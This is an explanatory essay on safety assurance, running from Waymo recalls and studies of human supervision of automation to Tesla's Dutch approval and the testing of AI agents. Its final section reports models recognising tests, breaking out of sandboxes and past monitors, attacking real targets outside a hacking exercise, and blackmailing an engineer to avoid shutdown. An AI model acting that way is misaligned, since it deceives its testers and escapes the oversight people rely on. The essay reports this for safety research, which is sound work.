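A company that recalls vehicles in the United States for a software fault reports the defect to NHTSA and describes the remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can update them without asking anyone to take them to a garage. Its reports on three faults show how well its in-service monitoring worked.

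#### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, which later proved to be the first known case of the fault. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced it to a new prediction method in the August software release. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that gave staying stopped priority over clearing the way. NHTSA's recall report (25E084) links the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

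The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that certain updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have received the updates yet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused, saying its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

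The violations continued. The NTSB is investigating Waymo cars that passed school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The remedy therefore didn't solve the whole problem, but it may have helped. The period after the update was more than five times as long as the two months in which the faulty release was in wide use, so it could contain most of the incidents even if they had become much rarer. Not every later incident had the original cause, either. A better rule for yielding to buses would not have corrected the remote assistant's wrong answer on 12 January.

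Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The 12 citations linked to the fault came within about 50 days. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 34 in the roughly 140 days of school term between the start of April and early November. Receiving none puts the upper limit for the new rate at 3 ÷ 34, or 9% of the old rate. This would be good evidence of improvement if the cars met as many buses as before and police were as likely to cite them. NHTSA has kept its total count of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't check the claim against incidents that led to no citation.

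#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives no cause for the fault.

The same day, Waymo introduced its stopgap weather and map restrictions, and it was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The restrictions depend on forecasting floods correctly, so a car running the same software could still encounter deep water from a burst water main on a dry day.

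In January, Zipper had already listed driving into flood water among the mistakes that self-driving cars make and people generally don't, and linked to a September 2025 article about Waymo cars stuck in a Phoenix flood. The recall report mentions only the April event. If the Phoenix cars failed in the same way, Waymo had seven months before that event to add the scenario to its tests.

#### Freeway construction zones

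On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures and improved their response. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

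The April measures did not prevent the May events. Better information about planned closures helps a car avoid a closed ramp, but it doesn't make the car treat a line of cones as a barrier when it is avoiding something else. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in the second half of June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. Waymo filed its report a week later, too soon to establish whether the second remedy had worked.

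### How a good average can include a repeated failure

Serious crashes are rare even when a car does something dangerous, so a fleet can repeat a fault many times and still crash much less often than human drivers. In an invented example, a fleet drives 50 million miles in three months and illegally passes all 10,000 stopped school buses it meets. If one such pass in 10,000 seriously injures a child, the fault causes one serious crash on average. With one more serious crash from other causes, the fleet has two in total. Human drivers would have ten over the same distance, so the fleet can still report an 80% reduction.

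If the fleet illegally passed only 1% of the school buses it encountered, it would commit 100 violations a quarter but cause a crash this way about once every 25 years. An engineer who divided violations by encounters with school buses would find the problem within days.

Waymo's low average crash rate is a strong reason to let its cars keep operating while it repairs a fault, but the cars still endanger children getting off a bus. The low rate doesn't justify leaving cars in a situation where they fail if the company can easily avoid that situation. Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the May events, but kept its cars near schools during pick-up times. Avoiding a few streets for an hour or two each day would have disrupted its service less than restricting freeway driving.

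### Turning events into scenarios

Developers have to decide in advance which results would count against the safety case. In the invented school-bus example from the previous section, the claim was no more than one failure in 100,000 encounters. If that claim were true, the chance of at least one failure in the first 10,000 encounters would be at most about 10%, and the chance of two or more would be at most about one in 200. The developer should investigate the first failure and withdraw the claim after the second.

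This calculation requires a count of encounters as well as failures, so cars should log every stopped school bus they meet, including the ones they handle correctly. As in road tests, the count also needs checking against evidence from outside the driving software. In Austin, for example, cameras on the buses recorded the vehicles that passed them.

Developers who test with a person on board often count *disengagements*, the times when that person takes over. The count is convenient but can mislead. Zhao and Salako's group warn against basing safety claims on a falling trend in this count. The car may be improving, but the person may also have come to trust it too much and stopped intervening.

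Each confirmed failure should then become a set of related test scenarios. A recording of the 12 January incident would test only one bus, one street and one wrong answer. Engineers could vary the number of passing vehicles, the wording of the question to the assistant and how clearly the cameras see the lights. They should also ask what else could lead to the same dangerous decision. After the Phoenix closures, a search for every way a car could enter a construction zone might have included cones beside an open lane, a month before seven cars drove between such cones.

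New failures also affect the coverage figures. If a type of event occurs more often than the developer assumed, it needs a greater exposure weight. If it was missing from the list, the developer should raise the estimate of unseen types and test more before the next expansion. The family of scenarios stays in the test set permanently, since a later update could bring the fault back.

These checks depend on companies reporting candidly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Zipper notes that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened.

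Even when companies report crashes honestly, the reports are hard to use without mileage. IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to disclose mileage, and to record injuries and airbag deployments in the same way as other federal crash databases. Waymo supports better reporting requirements, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that legislation in Congress has stalled. Better reporting will become more important as fleets grow. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about five times its present number, so a fault that now causes one violation a week could soon cause five a week.

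## Dividing decisions between machines and trained operators

Most machines that make safety-critical decisions rely on people in some way, as Waymo's cars rely on remote staff. The developer therefore has to divide the decisions between the machine and those people, and show that the division works.

### Four ways to divide a decision

A person can decide with the machine's advice, supervise the machine, or step in only when it alerts them, or the machine can decide alone. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) uses four similar categories: assistive, supervised, alternative and autonomous. The FAA applies them to individual tasks because a single aircraft usually mixes them. On a modern airliner, for example, computers meter fuel to the engines and pilots cannot do it by hand, but pilots must supervise the autopilot.

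| Who decides | What to show about the machine | What to show about the person | What to show about the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, with advice | Its advice is usually right and comes early enough to check | They can decide without it and will reject bad advice | They can carry on if the advice stops |
| The machine, under supervision | It seldom fails, and a person can tell when it does | They notice a failure after hours without one | They can take over before anyone is hurt |
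| The machine, until it calls a person | It recognises its limits and stays safe while it waits | They still have the skill and can quickly grasp the situation | How long it takes, and what happens if nobody answers |
| The machine alone | It copes with all the conditions it may meet, including its own faults | Nobody needs to be ready to do this task | A fallback takes the person's place |

A supervisor has to notice trouble without being alerted, while a person on call can wait for an alarm. Drivers who are supposed to supervise a car may gradually start to act as if they were on call, and then nobody is looking for the failures that the car can't detect.

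### Experiments on supervision

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers a simple flight simulation in half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched a set of gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught about 33% of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did very well in both cases. People could evidently monitor the gauges, but they neglected to when they had other tasks and the system seemed dependable.

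People also follow bad advice from machines. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a similar task, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it. The group later found that airline pilots made such errors too, and that crews of two did no better than pilots working alone.

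Research on automated driving usually measures how quickly drivers take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found a mean of 2.7 seconds, but some drivers take much longer. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph with no emergency, their times ranged from about 2 seconds to 26 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels half a mile.

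A driver can also watch the road and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track study in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable car. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car failed to respond to a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path, 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to respond to it.

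Attention may also decline over weeks of use. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten drivers a Volvo with lane-centring for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but a short test of new users would have missed the change.

#### Loss of skill

A person who seldom does a task may be unable to do it when the machine stops doing it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display.

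Doctors may lose skills in the same way. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in examinations done without AI, they found growths in 22.4%. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

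The FAA warns that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to do the same tasks without it, and encourages airlines to maintain hand-flying skills. It also acknowledges that there is no current method for working out which skills pilots no longer need, so an airline that drops a skill from training because the automation is reliable cannot be sure its pilots won't need it.

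### Why a supervisor may not be a separate safeguard

Suppose an automatic system fails dangerously once in 10,000 flights. A designer who assumes that pilots miss 1% of failures will predict one accident in a million flights. If pilots instead miss 67%, as the volunteers did with the constantly reliable system, there will be one in about 15,000. Trained pilots would probably do better, but the designer has to measure how much better.

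The two error rates also affect each other. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, pilots will have less reason to watch it. If the share of failures they miss then rises from 10% to 60%, accidents will fall by only 40%, instead of the 90% the engineers expected. Pilots may also rely on the same faulty sensor as the machine, in which case they have no independent evidence that anything is wrong.

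Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of a manufacturer relying on an untested assumption about pilots. One faulty sensor could make the aircraft's MCAS software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise the movement and respond within about four seconds. NTSB investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this response in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The crews of two airliners faced those alarms at once, and 346 people died when the planes crashed. A congressional inquiry reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and that Boeing had classed the result as catastrophic.

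### When people do rescue the system

In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32 blew apart and damaged many of the aircraft's other systems. Five pilots happened to be on the flight deck. The aircraft stayed controllable, so they could spend about 50 minutes working through the warnings before landing safely with 469 people on board.

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had far less time in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors at night over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The aircraft began to stall within a minute and hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

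Two accidents suggest what a developer should test, though they can't establish a rule. A rescue is more likely if the machine leaves the aircraft stable while the operators work out what has happened. The operators also need information that doesn't come from the failed part, and recent practice at flying without that part.

A realistic test would surprise pilots with a failure after a long, uneventful flight. The developer would need about 300 such surprises without a miss to show with 95% confidence that pilots miss fewer than one failure in 100. Pilots who have been surprised once will be watching for another failure, so the test would need nearly 300 different pilots. That is expensive, but without it there is little evidence for the "one in 100" in the designer's calculation.

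### A tool or a colleague

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer and never as a human. An AI system can perform autopilot functions, but in the FAA's view it can't be a copilot, because a pilot can't reason or negotiate with it and it doesn't fail in the ways a person does. It can't be accountable either. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility moves to the system's designers. The FAA's later framework also discourages the words "teaming" and "assistant".

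The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is more willing than the FAA to describe AI as part of a team. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) takes a "human-centric" approach and divides AI applications into assistance to humans, "human-AI teaming" and advanced automation. Both regulators want a clear division of duties, so they differ partly in wording. The FAA's caution is still sensible, because pilots who think of software as a colleague may expect it to tell them when it is confused, as a human copilot can.

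#### Flying with fewer pilots

EASA has also studied whether automation could replace some of the second pilot's work. One proposal would keep two pilots on board but let one rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. The other, more ambitious proposal would have a single pilot for the whole flight.

The study, *eMCO-SiPO* (2025), concluded that with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the first arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and no second pilot would be there to catch mistakes. The resting pilot might also be groggy when woken for an emergency, which would make the handover especially slow.

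This result doesn't prove that such flights would be dangerous, and better cockpits could change it. But the companies that want fewer pilots have to produce the evidence that these flights are safe. Besides a good autopilot, they would need something to replace the second pilot's checks on the first.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that drives on city streets and motorways under a driver's supervision. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over at once. Sensors monitor their eyes and check that their hands are available. The system warns drivers who don't pay attention and temporarily locks them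 out if they persist.

#### The regulator's case

According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW studied the system for more than 18 months. It carried out over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. It also checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its own data. RDW now requires safety reports every month instead of every year.

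By June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". San Vicente (2026) reports in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* that by late November RDW had still not had to intervene over such an incident. The record is hard to interpret because RDW's explanation doesn't define "relevant". It also can't show much about deaths, because even at the American rate, ordinary drivers would have had only about 0.2 deaths over that distance.

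In April, RDW said that strict driver monitoring made Tesla's system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it was saying "at least as safe". Both statements compare the system with other driver assistance, so they leave open whether drivers would be safer without any assistance.

#### The company's case

Tesla argues that the system already prevents crashes. Reuters reported Tesla's figures from more than 100 million kilometres of driving in five European countries between April and August. Cars using the system had three collisions on highways and nine on other roads, while manually driven cars had 137 on highways and 490 on other roads.

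Those counts mean little without the distance that each group drove on each kind of road. Drivers may also switch the system off when conditions are difficult. Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. If a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the collision count doesn't include the software's failure, so regulators also need to know how often drivers had to intervene and how often they were too late.

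Tesla's earlier studies have other weaknesses. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal, describes one study that compared Tesla's professional drivers using Full Self-Driving with ordinary owners driving manually. The professionals had driven too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as hard braking and honking instead. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

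#### The safety groups' case

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects mainly to the supervisor's role. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC argues that the more capable a system appears, the worse drivers become at supervising it, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. In the test-track experiment, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, and a camera would have classed them as attentive, which supports ETSC's point about the limits of monitoring.

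ETSC also cites an NTSB investigation into two fatal crashes in which drivers' over-reliance on Ford's hands-free system played a part. US investigators are also examining whether Tesla's American software runs red lights and fails to warn drivers when its cameras' view is impaired. RDW replies that the American and European versions aren't comparable. That may be true of the software, but drivers in both places have the same difficulty paying attention.

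In its letter to ministers, *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), ETSC asks how RDW assessed over-reliance during months of ordinary use. It says it doesn't oppose the technology in principle, but wants countries to wait for public answers and good evidence from Dutch roads. It also notes that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate if something goes wrong.

#### The undisclosed evidence

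RDW told Reuters that publishing the details of its safety review would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails obtained for *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, wants RDW's tests and analysis made public. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026) that regulators in six other countries, including Germany, are also withholding test data.

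According to the same article, the American statistics that Tesla gave to European regulators were flawed because they compared Tesla's rate of crashes serious enough to fire an airbag with a national rate that included minor crashes. RDW says it did not rely on those figures, and the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

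Outsiders can't check whether RDW did everything it describes. RDW could publish how many surprise failures it staged, how long drivers took to respond and how many never did, while keeping Tesla's software and designs secret. Those results matter most for a supervised system, and other countries are relying on RDW's work to decide how to vote.

#### The vote across the EU

Countries have already obtained some changes to Tesla's system. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the system originally let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit, and that Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. In November, RDW approved a reduction of this margin to 10%. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and they get earlier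 warnings when they stop paying attention. Jakobi also reports that the European Commission considers further changes necessary before approval across the EU.

On 4 December, France's transport minister said that the country would vote to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level at a meeting scheduled for 15 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. About a dozen have accepted the system nationally, but most are small. If the proposal fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

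France has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. This monitoring would help most if Tesla had to report drivers' late and missed interventions as well as collisions.

### A worked choice: when to drive on past a school bus

Suppose a car has stopped 10 metres from an oncoming school bus, and either a trained operator or the machine must decide when it may set off. As in the invented safety case, the car may wrongly drive past the bus no more than once in 100,000 encounters.

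If a driver uses the car's advice to make decisions, the developer has to test drivers with both good and bad advice. The developer can't safely assume that human judgement is sound, as the other drivers in Austin showed.

If the car decides under supervision, the driver has to stop it when it sets off wrongly. Suppose it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the driver can brake at 7. After t seconds, it has travelled t² metres and reached a speed of 2t. To stop within 10 metres, the driver must start braking by the time given by:

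t² + (2t)² ÷ (2 × 7) = 10, so t ≈ 2.8 seconds

The mean takeover time across the 129 studies was 2.7 seconds, which means many drivers would take over too late. A child crossing in front of the bus would be even closer.

If the car calls a remote assistant, it stays stopped while it waits, so the assistant's accuracy matters rather than the time taken to answer. Suppose the car asks for help in one in 50 encounters while the signal is on, and sets off if the assistant wrongly answers that it is off. The assistant can then be wrong no more than once in 2,000 questions, even if the car itself never makes a mistake. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 realistic questions without a wrong answer.

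If the car decides alone, it stays stopped until its cameras show that the signal has ended or the bus has moved off.

| Who decides | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, with advice | Trials with right and wrong advice | Drivers already pass stopped buses |
| Car, with a supervising driver | Surprise failures, with drivers braking within 2.8 seconds | The average driver barely manages this |
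| Remote assistant, when asked | 6,000 questions without a wrong answer | One mistake can release the car |
| Car alone | 300,000 simulated encounters without a failure, plus track tests | Dim or dirty lamps may fool the cameras; some waits will be long |

The best choice here is to let the car decide alone when to set off, and to let a remote assistant order it to wait longer but never to go. The developer can test the car's decision hundreds of thousands of times, and under this rule an assistant's mistake can only delay the car, usually briefly because the bus soon leaves. At a flooded road, the same rule could leave the car stuck for hours, so a person might need the authority to turn it round, but still not to send it through the water.

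## Assuring AI agents whose situations cannot be listed in advance

Engineers could write the school-bus requirements because a car has one job, in surroundings they can describe. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, and people can ask it to do almost anything those tools allow. The same agent might repair a website and then settle a customer's complaint.

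The developer of an AI agent can't write down its operating domain, so there is no fixed total against which to measure coverage. The agent's inputs are open-ended text, and some come from people who try to make it misbehave by hiding instructions in a web page it will read. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Testers often have no agreed right answer, so they compare the model with an existing system or with expert opinion. A supplier may also change its model without notifying the companies that build on it.

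An agent may also recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run cleaner during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, cites earlier work that measured how well nine leading models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. A score of 0.95 means the model would rate a test transcript as more test-like than a real one 95% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

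The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

An agent may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, but if it does act on it, the effect on test results could be large. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 96% of test runs as tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of all test runs and will underestimate the true rate by a factor of 25.

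A model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation.

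Testers can compare how often a model mentions that it may be in a test during testing and during real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a language model called Beam and finds similar rates in both, except in one group of tests. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because such mentions were frequent enough to undermine the evaluation.

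### Recent results

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5.

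Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, so some of the fall from 39% could come from better recognition of tests. Anthropic also looked for unspoken recognition, using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked recognition of a test to a definite choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. The two models still misbehaved about equally often, which is weak evidence that the improvement is partly real. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

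AISI separately tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox when told to. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs it didn't refuse, or about 16% of all runs if it refused as often there as it did overall. Earlier models succeeded in under 15% of attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An agent that rarely misbehaves unprompted may therefore still be able to get past its restrictions.

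Training can also improve a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training directly on similar cases improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task much less like the test, cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. An assessor should therefore ask what a model was trained on before accepting its score, and rely more on audits that the training team could not have imitated.

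### The audit-gap argument

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that better tests would not solve the underlying problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. Laws increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks some hidden property, such as an objective that it pursues only when it expects nobody to notice.
2. Behavioural tests record only what the model does during the tests.
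3. A model that hides the objective in every test leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. Testers therefore can't use the record to tell which model they have.

They call this mismatch an *audit gap*. For each law, they measure the distance between the level of access to the model needed to produce the evidence the law accepts and the level that independent testers can routinely get. Their scale starts with watching behaviour and reading the developer's documents, then rises through partial and full access to the model's workings to "state-embedded" access. If the evidence requires partial access to the workings and testers can only watch behaviour, the gap is two steps.

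Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and discussed seven in detail. All seven had at least one gap, though Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme came close to having none for claims about specific, measurable behaviour.

These ratings are less solid than the four-step argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and had to judge what each one presumes. Their table lists the same access for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and for SB-53, a Californian law on advanced AI, but rates only the European gap as one that better access arrangements could currently close. The difference seems to come from their view of what SB-53's claims about catastrophic capabilities would need, which is open to dispute. A company can also comply with a law by filing documents, even if nobody could verify their claims.

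#### How much a clean record proves

The third step assumes perfect concealment. Suppose instead that a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in one test in 1,000. The chance that it would pass 3,000 tests without revealing it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assessor who initially put the probability of a hidden objective at 10% would lower it to about 0.5% after 3,000 clean tests. If such a model would never reveal its objective, the probability stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

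The disagreement is therefore about how often a deceptive model would fail to hide its misbehaviour, and testers can't learn that from tests that found no misbehaviour. Mythos 5 misbehaved openly, so current models evidently don't hide everything. But testers can only get such examples from models that fail to hide their behaviour.

Seth and Sankarapu are right that clean tests alone, however many, cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective. They go too far if they mean that behaviour provides no evidence about it, because a clean record makes it less likely that the model has a hidden objective that would sometimes show in its behaviour. They say they would revise their position if evaluators began routinely using behaviour alone to catch such objectives before release.

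Defenders of behavioural testing point out that regulators accept probabilistic evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, and engineers have long studied the failures. An aircraft engine also does not run better because it is being inspected.

#### Claims that behaviour can support

Much of what a buyer needs to know doesn't involve hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model *has* a capability, or to bound its bias or errors under specified conditions. Testers can check a claim about a stated use because that use defines an operating domain, which the model alone doesn't have.

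The developer can also limit the harm a model could do, whatever its objectives are. This approach, known as *AI control*, relies on restricted permissions, monitors and human checks. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control supports a claim about the arrangements around the model, while some laws concern the model itself. That is true, but someone about to give an agent access to a bank account mostly needs to know how much money the agent could lose.

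### What evidence from inside the model could add

Seth and Sankarapu would add three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is deceptive, from the numbers the model computes as it works.
- In *activation patching*, researchers replace or switch off some of those numbers to find out which parts of the model produce a behaviour.
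- A *before-and-after comparison* checks whether the relevant pattern appeared during safety training.

Some early results are good. In one set of concealment scenarios that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, teams searched for an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. The teams with tools for studying the model's workings did much better than a team without access to the model's data, although the data may account for part of their advantage.

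A probe learns from existing examples of deception, so it could miss a kind that nobody has thought to include. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites a warning that probes can respond to a prompt's format instead of its meaning. Seth and Sankarapu concede that internal evidence might be as fragile as behavioural evidence. They propose requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree, but this helps less if researchers use the same examples for each.

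The trial Seth and Sankarapu propose is also narrower than their argument. It covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which a verifier can check on cases the developer hasn't seen. Their example is a model refusing to give detailed help with biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objective doesn't fit that form, so even a successful trial would leave the original problem open. Probes can already be run in secure hardware on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they call the full method "aspirational" for the largest models.

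A more immediate use would be to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to weaken its response to being in a test, and the model then behaved more as it does in real use. A developer could run the same sandbox scenarios with and without that change and publish both rates. If the rate rose from 3.1% to 20% with the change, the original figure would be very weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

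### How developers structure these safety cases

Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for AI safety cases. They distinguish claims about properties, constraints and capabilities, and match these with several kinds of argument. One is a comparative argument that the AI is no worse than what it replaces, which helps when testers have no agreed right answer. Other templates cover systems that change after release and thresholds for acceptable risk.

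Anthropic has published arguments of this sort about its own models. An early one was Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, who judged the risk of a catastrophe from the models' own misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". The company released it with an internal review and one by METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, builds its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims. They include the following:

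- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately.
- Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
- If a model did have such misalignment, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Seth and Sankarapu say that claims like the second can't be verified from behaviour. Anthropic states it as a probability and, besides tests, supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and an analysis of how it trained the current models. The third claim provides some protection if the second is wrong. But the two could fail together, because a model able to hide misalignment from testers might also be able to hide its actions from monitors. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise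 tests more than it believes.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening, which is a further reason for caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because incidents in hacking tests had made the company more uncertain.

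### A worked claim: refunds of up to £100

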